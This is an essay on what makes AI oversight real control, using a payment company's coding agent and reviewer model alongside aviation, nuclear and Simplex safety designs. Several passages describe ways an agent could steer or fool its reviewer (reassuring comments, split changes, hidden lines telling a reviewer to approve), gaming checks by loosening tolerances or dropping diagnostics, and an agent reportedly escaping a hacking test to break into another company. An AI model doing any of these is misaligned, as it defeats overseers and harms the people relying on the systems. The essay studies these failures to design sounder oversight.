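# What makes AI oversight real control: asymmetry and independent failure between overseer and overseen

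## What it means for one system to control another

In AI oversight, one party (the overseer) watches what an AI system (the overseen) does and has a means of correcting or stopping it. The overseer can be a person, a committee, a short program that checks a few rules, or a second AI model. Oversight may give real control over the overseen system or only appear to, and people who study it disagree about what makes the difference.

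Suppose a company runs its own payment software and a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs with little step-by-step direction, proposes changes to it many times a day. A second model, the reviewer, reads each change and either blocks it or approves it. Approved changes go live and affect customers' money without any person having read them. One day the agent rewrites the code that retries failed refunds, and the new version would pay some customers twice. The company installed the reviewer to catch changes like this. Whether the reviewer is a working safeguard or just a second program that nearly always approves depends on its place in the process, what it can see, and how it is related to the agent.

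### Watching and stopping

"Oversight" and "control" are near synonyms in ordinary speech, and the European Union's AI Act and other regulatory texts rely on both terms without a settled meaning for either. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish them by timing and level. On their account, control is operational, happens before or while the system runs, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to do better. They allow that some oversight is preventative, as when testers attack a system before its release, but someone must then act on the findings, which counts as control.

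If the reviewer read the day's changes each night and filed a report, it might well detect the double refunds. The company could then fix the code and write to its customers, but the money would already be gone. The same model could prevent the loss if it reviewed changes before release. So oversight, in the broad sense of watching and reviewing, amounts to control only if it can change what happens in time.

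Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find a similar confusion in the phrase "human in the loop". A colleague who keeps you in the loop sends you information, normally without expecting you to act on it. In an engineer's control loop, readings flow from sensors to a controller, and instructions flow back to the parts that move. The phrase can therefore make an arrangement that only informs people sound as if it gives them control. Wilson and colleagues also argue that automated decision systems have no return path at all, so any talk of loops is misleading. That seems too strong for the payment company, where a blocked change can go back to the agent for revision. Checking for a return path is still a good first test of any claim of oversight.

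Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two causal roles for a human in an automated process. In a constitutive role, the human is a gate, and the process yields no decision without their contribution. In a corrective role, the human is a switch. The process runs to its end by default, but the human can prevent, modify or override the result. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with two adjacent levels from an older scale of automation. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto. On the scale, this is one more increment, but Baum and Laux regard it as a change of kind. Their definitions concern humans but depend on causal position, so they apply equally well to a model. The payment reviewer is a gate. It would be a switch if the company let every change go live after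 ten minutes unless the reviewer objected. If the reviewer crashed, releases would stop under the current rule, whereas under the new one every change would go live after ten minutes.

But a gate alone is not enough for control. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate no matter how routine it has become, so a reviewer that approved every change would qualify. They say that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient. They also classify the human oversight that the AI Act requires as corrective, which places it outside the process, where its possible targets include whoever operates the gate. On that view, the payment reviewer is part of the process that someone else should oversee.

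For Baum and Laux, a human who reviews a batch of decisions before any of them takes effect is still intervening in real time, however long the batch has waited, while someone who reads the logs afterwards can only shape later decisions. People can also intervene in advance by setting limits that the system may not cross, and Baum and Laux suggest that this may stay workable for agents too fast for anyone to correct as they act. A cap on the size of any single refund would be one such limit, though it would not stop a small refund from being paid twice.

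It can be unclear where one system ends and another begins. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated factory line with a human quality controller at the end. One can draw it as two systems, production and inspection, or as a single system with a human inside it, and the physical arrangement is the same either way. They leave the choice to management but note that it can affect how people run the system in practice. The payment company could likewise buy the agent and the reviewer as one product. From outside, that product would look like a single coding system that makes fewer mistakes, with nobody overseeing it. So a diagram that shows the agent and the reviewer in separate boxes is poor evidence that they are independent.

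### Dennett's definition

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in his 1984 book *Elbow Room* that A controls B when A can bring B into any state in B's normal range that A wants it in. This definition covers people, animals and machines. It is limited to B's normal range, so a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. It also makes control relative to A's aims. Because the definition requires only an ability, A may control B for years without intervening.

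That ability is not unique to humans. In a draft *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), the computer scientist John McCarthy recalled a definition of "can" that he and Patrick Hayes had given in 1969 for systems of simple machines. Under that definition, automaton 1 can put automaton 3 in state 7 by time 10, but won't, if some sequence of signals from automaton 1 would have that effect but the sequence it actually sends does not. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) gives a stricter, formal definition. Let a device have a setup X and a yes-or-no output Y, and let Γ be the thing to be controlled. The device "semi-controls" Γ if for every value γ there is a setup x such that X = x forces Γ = γ. It "controls" Γ if for every yes-or-no question f about the value of Γ, and for each answer b, there is a setup that forces Y = f(Γ) = b. Full control in this sense requires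 reading the result correctly as well as being able to produce it. A reviewer might be able to keep any change out of the payment software without knowing which changes are sound.

Whether the reviewer has control under Dennett's definition depends on what B is and how its states are described. If B is the payment software, the reviewer can keep it in its present state or let it move to the state the agent has proposed. The reviewer writes no code, so it cannot bring about a third state, such as a version with the refund code repaired. On a strict reading, then, it does not control the software. On a coarser description, the software has only two states that matter, with or without an unsafe change live, and the reviewer can keep unsafe changes out by blocking them if it recognises them. If B is the agent, a block does not affect its next proposal unless the refusal reaches it. If the refusal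 does reach the agent, and the agent revises until something passes, repeated refusals can steer it, though slowly.

On Dennett's definition, the agent can also control the reviewer. The reviewer has two states, approve and block. The agent can make it block by submitting broken code. Suppose that, for any change, the agent can also find a reassuring comment or a way of splitting the change into harmless-looking pieces that makes the reviewer approve. The agent can then put the reviewer into either state, and so controls it. Whether the agent "wants" anything is a separate question, but a training process that rewards approved changes could lead it to the same inputs. The agent and the reviewer might each have some control over the other at the same time, so an overseer needs an asymmetry, a difference that lets it govern the agent without the agent governing it.

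Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, uses remote control and ballistic trajectories to show that causing something differs from controlling it. Someone who throws a stone causes it to land where it does but cannot correct its path after letting go, as the pilot of a model aircraft can. A refund is likewise beyond control once it has left the company's account. Control can also be a matter of degree. *Elbow Room* gives a yes-or-no definition, while *The contours of control* measures an agent's control by how often it succeeds across a large and well-selected set of counterfactual circumstances in which it has an intention and tries to carry it out. By that measure, a record of one thousand harmless changes, all correctly approved, is little evidence of the reviewer's control, because the relevant set has to include changes the agent has not proposed yet, and some that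 it might propose precisely because they would get past the reviewer.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are plausibly attainable and their outcome is not already certain. It distinguishes the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to reach them. Here the payment company is the entity and the reviewer is part of its system, so any control the reviewer provides is the company's. To be in control, the company must be able to set and reset its goals, and its system must have a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, a wide enough range of responses, and subsystems whose goals fit together. The paper adds that control always depends on who has it and at what level. For example, the company could lose control of its refund code for an afternoon but still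 control whether it uses the agent at all.

### Requisite variety

The requirement that a regulator have enough different responses comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of regulation in animals and machines. Ashby described regulation as a game in which a disturbance occurs, the regulator picks a response, and a table gives the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response.

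Suppose the reviewer cannot block changes and can only correct the company's ledger afterwards, by adding or subtracting one euro. A faulty change leaves the ledger one euro too high, one euro too low, or three euros too high. The target is an error of zero.

| Error caused by the change | Reviewer subtracts 1 | Reviewer adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +2 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 |
| +3 | +2 | +4 |

The reviewer can cancel the errors of +1 and −1 but not +3, even if it knows exactly what has happened. Ashby proved a general limit for tables in which each column is a possible response and no outcome appears twice in the same column. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator must use a new column for each disturbance, because a column it has already used cannot give the same outcome again. With two columns, it runs out at the third disturbance. The number of different outcomes is therefore at least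 the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Here that is 3/2, so there must be at least two outcomes.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the result in a form that suits larger cases:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, all on a logarithmic scale. K is buffering, the variety that the situation absorbs by itself. In the ledger table K is zero, so the reviewer cannot remove the remaining log₂ 3 − log₂ 2, or about 0.58 bits, of variety.

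A controller can have less variety than whatever disturbs the thing it controls. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the stronger version people often quote, which requires at least as much variety, because it leaves out K. Its example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Under the stronger version, a reviewer with two possible verdicts could not control an agent that can write any program. But restoring the reviewer's power to block similarly adds a third column to the table, with a zero in every row, because a change that never goes live causes no error. A veto works whatever the change is, so a fairly simple overseer can sometimes hold back a much more inventive system.

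A company that blocks every change has no use for a coding agent. The reviewer must approve sound changes and block unsound ones, so it must be able to tell them apart. Ashby himself concluded that a regulator can do no better than the information it receives allows. Suppose the reviewer sees only a one-paragraph summary of each change, and the agent's summary of the double-paying refund code is identical to the summary of a sound repair. The reviewer must treat the two alike and will get one of them wrong. Giving it more possible responses would not help, because requisite variety for an overseer with a veto depends mostly on what it can distinguish.

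Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that Ashby's principle is a limited tautology rather than a general law, and that treating it as an empirical truth can make designers miss options. Ashby would probably not have disputed that it is a tautology, since he presented it as a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table, which no experiment could overturn. The warning about missed options is more useful, because a designer who had only the ledger table in mind would look for more kinds of correction and might never think of a veto.

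### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask what whoever fills the overseer's role must be like. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if it has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. They assume a human overseer because their topic is oversight by at least one natural person. Whether any of the four conditions requires a human is a separate question.

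Causal power is the power to change the relevant part of the world, in this case the risk. Mere observers lack it, and so do overseers who have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that the workplace ignores by default. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one. The payment reviewer has causal power as long as the release system acts on its verdicts. If engineers switch the reviewer off whenever a deadline is close, its veto is a pseudo-option. A human reviewer who was bypassed in the same way would also lack causal power.

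Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. The knowledge need not be perfect. It sometimes includes social or cultural knowledge, where a person may have an advantage over a model, but that depends on the person, the model and the task, and the definition doesn't cover it. Sterz and colleagues also warn that seeing a system's output first can anchor a person's judgment, and they discuss having people form a judgment before they look. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish judgment formed independently of a system from judgment formed through it. A reviewer model that starts from the agent's own explanation of the refund code before reading the code may be judging through the agent.

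Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course of action open to it and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give bodily examples of what can undermine it: lack of sleep, intoxication, a seizure, or the tedium of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which nothing happens. A model doesn't get tired, but it can lose control of its verdicts in other ways. For example, a line hidden in the code under review might instruct any AI reading it to approve the change. If the reviewer complies, whoever wrote the line has made the decision. In a 2019 lecture, Dennett discusses the saying that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. He replies that loving your strings includes protecting them from people who would turn you into a puppet, which requires keeping your thinking private. An overseer is likewise easier to steer if the agent can read or predict its reasoning.

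The remaining condition is fitting intentions, where the case for a human looks strongest. The overseer must intend to reduce risk, with due regard for everyone's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who supervises a university's admissions system and overturns high rankings of applicants of colour, and a personnel manager who must catch unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on their four conditions, suggests that motivating and satisfying work can make suitable intentions more likely in people. For a model, training would have to make them more likely. A model can have or lack an intention if that means a stable disposition to choose the action that lowers the risk, but it is much less clear that a model can have one if intending involves caring how things turn out. Sterz and colleagues include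 the condition because an unwilling overseer won't make the effort, and that reason seems to require only the disposition.

They also say, more briefly, that an overseer is effective if and only if it is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. They define moral responsibility as the combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer model at the payment company that met those three conditions would therefore be morally responsible for the refunds, which few people would accept. The natural fix is to require something more for responsibility, but then a model might be an effective overseer without being a responsible one. Anyone who insists on a human overseer would then need evidence that models fail the four conditions in practice, or a ground other than risk reduction. One such ground is meaningful human control, the standard that a system must respond to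 human reasons and that its conduct must be traceable to a person who understands it.

### The conditions in dispute

The four conditions mostly describe the overseer alone. But the agent might control the reviewer, which suggests that the relation between the two also matters. Writers on AI oversight disagree about which features of that relation are necessary.

Control could rest on an asymmetry of authority, where the reviewer can stop the agent's changes and the agent cannot overrule, alter or bypass the reviewer. It could also rest on an asymmetry of information, where the reviewer sees everything the agent does but the agent cannot see how the reviewer reaches its verdicts. A third possibility is an asymmetry of capability, where one of the two is better at the relevant task. This can favour the agent, as when a weak reviewer checks the work of a much stronger agent.

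An asymmetry of stakes is a difference in what each party stands to lose if a bad action goes through. The usual way to create stakes is accountability, in which an actor must answer for its conduct and its future depends on the answer. But Sterz and colleagues caution that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding.

Failure independence differs from asymmetry because two equally matched systems can have it. It holds when the overseer is no more likely to err on the cases where the overseen system errs than on other cases. If both of the company's models learned about refunds from the same faulty examples, the reviewer will tend to approve the changes the company installed it to catch.

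## The view that an overseer must be a different kind of system

Engineers have long built machines that overrule people and other machines. An implanted defibrillator, for example, monitors a patient's heartbeat and gives a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Such devices have a narrow task, their own evidence about the danger, and the power to act whatever the person or machine they oversee is doing. On the safety engineer's view, these features give an overseer control, and it can have them without being intelligent or human.

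The blogger henryaj, in *You've got it* (May 2026), applies this view to AI. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a mode in which a second classifier checks the agent's commands for safety without human intervention. henryaj uses this mode a lot but worries about having one Claude model judge another, because the two have overlapping training and perhaps the same blind spots. henryaj compares this with terrain-following radar and defibrillators, which are different kinds of system from pilots and cardiologists, not inferior versions of them, and which each look for something specific. Two Claudes are "the same kind of mind reviewing the same work". The essay argues by analogy and doesn't measure how often two Claudes make the same mistake, so its argument depends heavily on how these machines actually work.

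### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

henryaj's main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain why the US Air Force wanted it. Pilots flying working aircraft into the ground accounted for a quarter of the fighters the Air Force had lost over forty years. Cockpit warnings had to sound early enough for the pilot to react, so they often sounded when nothing was wrong, and pilots learned to ignore them. Other pilots missed the warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. More training didn't help.

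Auto GCAS takes the aircraft's position from its navigation system and looks up the surrounding terrain in a stored digital map. A version from the 1980s used a radar altimeter instead, which measured the height of the ground directly below but couldn't detect a hill ahead. The current software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the system immediately rolled the wings level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It scans a roughly fan-shaped area of the map ahead, divides it into strips across the flight path, and keeps the highest point in each strip, which reduces the terrain to a single line of heights. If the predicted escape path touches that line, the system flies the escape manoeuvre itself, cancelling the pilot's inputs where necessary. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, a recorded voice says "you've got it" and the system returns control to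 the pilot.

A pilot can dive towards a hillside without triggering Auto GCAS as long as there is still room to pull out, because the system tests the escape path rather than the present course. In May 2016 a student over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled it out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the instructor only learned from the flight recording whether the student had woken up or the system had acted.

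The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot's mission, and to prevent collisions. It stays inactive if preventing a collision might endanger the aircraft or obstruct the mission. Ranking collision prevention last is surprising for a safety device, but pilots would probably want the system switched off if they expected it to take the controls during low flying.

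Its record is good. Airman Magazine reports that the Air Force's tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. According to an undated page from the FAA VAIL project, F-16s have had no accident of this kind in the more than eight years since installation.

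Auto GCAS can overrule a pilot, even though it is far less capable than one at everything except this task. Its evidence is less separate than henryaj's contrast suggests, because it depends on the aircraft's ordinary navigation equipment. Some of that equipment has no backup, and the designers added monitors that check that these components are working before the system may act. The system can protect the student because the blackout disables him but leaves the navigation and the map working, whereas a second pilot in the same turn might have blacked out too.

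The handover after an intervention also matters. An unconscious pilot usually wakes up, and a disoriented one can look at the instruments, so the system needs to fly the aircraft for only a few seconds. At the payment company, a block returns the work to the same coding agent, which may still have whatever fault produced the double refunds. henryaj's complaint that nobody is there to take control back therefore applies to more than the missing human, because whoever or whatever takes over has to be in a better state than before the intervention.

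### Keeping protection apart from control

U.S. regulations require a similar separation inside nuclear power plants. A reactor's control system keeps power and temperature where the operators want them, while its protection system shuts the reactor down when measurements pass set limits. Criterion 24 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* requires enough separation that if any single part of the control system fails, the remaining equipment still meets every requirement for the protection system. The two systems may share a part, such as a sensor, only if the same holds when that part fails or is out of service.

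Criterion 22 deals with causes that could disable several protection channels together, such as an earthquake, a maintenance error or the accident itself. Designers must use diversity as far as practical to prevent this, for instance by measuring different physical quantities or building components that work on different principles. Two identical pressure gauges give some protection against one gauge breaking, but little against a condition that makes all gauges of that design read low.

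Under Criterion 23, the protection system must also fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or becomes disconnected. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and an unnecessary manoeuvre could itself cause a crash, so Auto GCAS does nothing in uncertain cases. The payment company is more like the reactor because a change to the refund code can usually wait, which is a good reason to keep requiring the reviewer's approval before a change goes through.

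### Simplex

Software engineers have generalised the idea into what Hobbs and colleagues call run time assurance. A primary controller, which may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, proposes an input u_des. A separate mechanism takes that proposal and the current state x, and outputs u_act, the input the machine receives. It lets the proposal through if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with the closest safe input.

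"Safe" here means more than "nothing has gone wrong yet". In a simplified version of one of their examples, a car is a distance d from a wall and approaching at speed v, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most one unit per second. It can stop in time if and only if

v² ≤ 2d.

At a distance of 8 from the wall, the highest safe speed is 4. A car moving at 5 will hit the wall whatever the controller does next. The mechanism must therefore start braking at the boundary of the states from which the car can still stop, well before it reaches the wall.

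The calculation doesn't depend on who is driving, so the proof covers a learner, a racing driver and a neural network equally, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they replace one with another. This is the best argument for using such a mechanism on AI systems that nobody can verify directly. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, which the mechanism supplements but doesn't replace, and that a guarantee derived from a mathematical model no longer holds if the real machine differs too much from the model. For example, the formula above would let the car go too fast on ice.

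The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces its principle with a sorting problem. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify, and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that someone has proved correct. The engineer lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then quickly checks that the result is in order. If the fast program finishes late or its answer fails the check, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead. The combination always sorts correctly, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

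A flight computer often can't check a steering command this way. Simplex checks only whether a simple, trusted controller could still recover from the state that follows the command. If it could, Simplex allows the complex controller's command, and if not, the simple controller takes over. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is sophisticated, while its secondary one uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary one can handle.

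The two controllers on the 777 are both flight-control software, so they are hardly different kinds of system in henryaj's sense. Foo argues in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on an earlier paper by Sha, that the key to reliability is a simple and reliable core, not the degree of diversity. Splitting a budget between two different designs can even reduce reliability. In Mehmood's (2021) Black-Box Simplex, engineers don't have to verify even the backup controller. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that should lead to safety, and a decision module checks the sequence while the system runs. If a later check fails, the module falls back on the last sequence that passed. The backup can therefore be as opaque as the controller it replaces, as long as the check is sound.

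When one Claude reviews another, replacing the reviewer with another company's model or making the models differ by design (engineered heterogeneity) may well help, but neither supplies a simple core. Experiments have found that even programs written independently by separate teams can fail on the same inputs. Simplex requires a part of the system that someone can verify, that the complex part can't corrupt, and that acts in time.

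### Two accidents

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 aboard. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, calculates the time to their closest approach, and directs the two crews to move in opposite vertical directions. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a single controller in Zurich was moving between two radar screens ten feet apart, with the telephones and a visual conflict alert out of service. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

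The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after TCAS issued its instructions. TCAS had a narrow task and its own sensors, but it didn't have final authority. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller's instructions, and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, while the Boeing's operator trained its crews to follow TCAS. Investigators found that both crews had followed their training.

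Authority was the condition that failed at Überlingen. TCAS had authority over only one of the aircraft, which was arguably more dangerous than having it over neither, because the Boeing descended on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb. In *Überlingen*, MiGFlug, a company that runs an aviation blog, quotes the German investigators' conclusion that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. MiGFlug also reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization settled the matter in November 2003 by giving TCAS precedence over controllers. So the rule that henryaj cites as a model, that pilots must obey TCAS even against air traffic control, was unclear until after the fatal collision.

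The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite problem. Its MCAS program could push the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too high. MCAS could act against the pilots, although Boeing regarded it as a handling aid and not as a guard over them. In 2016 a test pilot found it countering his adjustments. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces MCAS's part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

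Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On both flights that crashed, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. A Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another engineer wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty, which it did not do on either flight. The version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker used two sensors. Boeing had counted on pilots to handle a malfunction but had not advised airlines to train them on MCAS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*.

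MCAS failed mainly for lack of evidence, since it had plenty of power but no adequate way of detecting that it was wrong. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) treats the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority as three separate safety issues, and the repairs addressed more than the sensor. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, MCAS now switches off unless both sensors agree, and the pilot always keeps enough pitch control to fly the aircraft. The F-16's designers had put "do no harm" ahead of preventing collisions for much the same reason.

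TCAS and MCAS were very different from the pilots whose aircraft they affected, so being a different kind of system is not enough for real control. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, TCAS lacked causal power over the Tupolev, and MCAS lacked epistemic access to the aircraft's true angle of attack.

### When there is no altitude to measure

The main objection to the engineer's view is that an AI agent's misconduct often has no simple signal. An aircraft's position, speed and heading, together with a map, are enough to tell whether it is about to hit the ground, but no instrument measures whether a change to the payment software is sound. An agent that hides a security hole in its code, or misleads its users about what the code does, may produce work in which each line looks ordinary. Sorting is unusually easy to check because the output only has to contain the same items as the input, in order.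 A check for double refunds is not enough to establish that refund code is good, since a program that paid no refunds at all would pass it.

The objection is right about judging code, but an overseer can often check what code does without judging the code itself. There are several simple checks of this kind at the payment company.

- A type checker, which verifies that each piece of data is of the kind the program expects, can reject code that passes a customer number where an amount in euros belongs. It would probably accept the double refund, because two payments of €40 are both perfectly good payments.
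- Permissions can keep the agent away from the bank credentials, the release system and the checks themselves. They wouldn't stop the faulty change, since the refund code is exactly what the company has asked the agent to edit.
- A spending limit bounds the loss. Suppose the company normally refunds €40,000 a day and sets a daily limit of €50,000. If the new code pays every customer twice, the limit stops it at €50,000 instead of €80,000. If it pays one customer in ten twice, and the refunds are of similar size, the total is €44,000 and the limit never applies.
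- A rule at the point of payment can allow only one payout for each approved refund request. This would catch the double refund directly, however the agent had written the code.

The last check is the company's closest equivalent to an altimeter, but it can fail as MCAS did. If the agent's code assigns the request numbers, it may give each retry a new number, and the check will count the retry as a separate request. The numbers have to come from a record the agent can't write to, such as customer service's list of approved refunds. The company can also copy the 777 by keeping the previous version of the refund code ready and returning to it when a check fails, which would be better than handing the problem straight back to the agent.

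Formal verification can make such checks more trustworthy. It proves mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs someone tries. A verified gatekeeper is a program, verified in this way, that lets an agent's action through only if it satisfies a stated rule. Verified gatekeepers for permissions already exist. The developers of Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for writing access rules, have proved properties of its decision procedure, including that an explicit prohibition always overrides a permission. In December 2025 Amazon announced a preview of a service that checks AI agents' tool calls against Cedar rules before the tools run.

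More ambitious proposals would have a gatekeeper verify the effects of an AI system's actions on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the model. This is run time assurance on a much larger scale, and the difficulty becomes getting the model and the specification right. Nobody has a model of a company's customers that is as reliable as the equations for a braking car. The proof for Cedar also doesn't show that the company wrote sensible rules, and a verified gatekeeper would allow the double refund if no rule mentioned it.

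For the payment company, simple checks can reliably prevent harms that someone has anticipated and can state in terms of records the agent doesn't control, and they can limit the size of some other harms. They do little about a refund policy that treats some customers unfairly, or customer data that leaks in a message the agent is allowed to send, so the company still needs a reviewer that can exercise judgment in those cases. None of these checks requires a human to approve individual payments, so a fully automated hierarchy could include them all, though in the engineer's view a hierarchy made up only of language models would not be enough.

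## The view that an overseer must have something to lose

An outsider cannot easily tell whether the payment company's reviewer has judged a change carefully. When the reviewer is a person, the employer relies partly on what that person would lose by doing the job badly. On one view of AI oversight, a reviewer model has nothing to lose, so it cannot make up for the fact that the model it reviews has nothing to lose either.

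The reasoning behind this view comes from *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), by DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory. The paper's main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent can read the error reports, change the settings and resubmit the job. It could get the job to finish by correcting the physics, but also by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that revealed the problem. Either shortcut would hide evidence that the scientists need.

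A human scientist could take the same shortcuts, but she would know that colleagues might find out and that she could lose access to the machine as a result. Her institution doesn't have to rely on her virtue alone, because the prospect of consequences affects her decision before she makes it. An AI agent has no career or professional standing. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but DeBardeleben calls this engineering feedback, not accountability, because it gives the agent no personal stake in what happens next. The people and institutions around the agent therefore bear the consequences of a bad decision, while nothing deters the agent from making it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

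Being able to predict consequences doesn't remove the asymmetry. An agent might correctly predict that a looser tolerance will hide a fault and still loosen it because the deployment rewards finished jobs. DeBardeleben doesn't assume that people behave well or that AI systems lack consciousness, and he expects many AI systems to outperform many people.

DeBardeleben applies the argument to an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test of its hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben objects to saying the agent went rogue, because on the available evidence it was still pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it. Calling it rogue suggests that the remedy is a better-behaved model. He would rather ask how success on a benchmark came to carry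 any authority over another company's computers.

DeBardeleben's argument is about the system that acts, but it extends easily to a reviewer, because approval is also an action. If the payment reviewer approves the double refund, the company loses the money and the engineers lose their weekend, while the reviewer loses nothing. DeBardeleben would let either a human or an independent system approve sensitive actions. He does not claim that someone in the chain of overseers must have something to lose, though the refund example may seem to support that view.

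### Engineered heterogeneity

His remedy is engineered heterogeneity, meaning the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to review it. In one version, a proposer drafts a change and a critic examines it together with the diagnostic evidence. A policy gate holds sensitive actions for further approval, and the component that carries them out can work only in a restricted area. An auditor later reads the whole record, because acceptable steps can add up to something unacceptable, as when an agent acquires one more permission each week.

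DeBardeleben wants the reviewer to have a different task or different information, and sometimes a different implementation. Running the same prompt twice doesn't count as a second review. If the proposer's goal is to finish the job, the critic's should be different, such as checking whether the change weakens the validation of the results. He also suggests rotating the roles among several models so that a stable weakness is harder to exploit. Models from different developers may have different blind spots, but he warns that they will still share many failures if their training was similar.

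The components can also fail together. They may rely on the same misleading context or compromised tool, one attacker may influence several of them, or a capable agent may learn to manipulate the review. DeBardeleben claims only that heterogeneity raises the number of things that must go wrong before a harmful action passes unnoticed. Heterogeneity gives no component anything to lose, so it is a substitute for stakes, and how well it works depends on how often the components fail separately.

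### When checking is worth the trouble

A small calculation shows what a stake contributes. Suppose that checking a change properly costs the reviewer 5 in time and effort, and that passing a violation costs the reviewer 1,000. Let p be the chance that the change contains a violation, and assume that a proper check always finds it. A reviewer who considers only its own costs will check if

p × 1,000 > 5,

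which means if p is above 0.5%. If a check found only half of all violations, the threshold would be 1%.

The 1,000 has to be the reviewer's own loss. If the company loses 1,000 from a bad change and the reviewer loses nothing, the left-hand side is zero and checking is never worth 5 to the reviewer, even when the reviewer is certain the change is faulty. A contractor who collects a fee for every review and never hears about the results is in this position.

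A human reviewer with the full 1,000 at stake will still stop checking if violations become rare enough. If the coding agent improves until only one change in 1,000 contains a violation, approving a change unchecked has an expected loss of 1, while checking it still costs 5. To keep the reviewer checking, the company would have to raise the reviewer's loss above 5,000 or bring the cost of a check below 1. This calculation assumes a perfectly alert reviewer, and there is evidence that human attention fades when nothing goes wrong.

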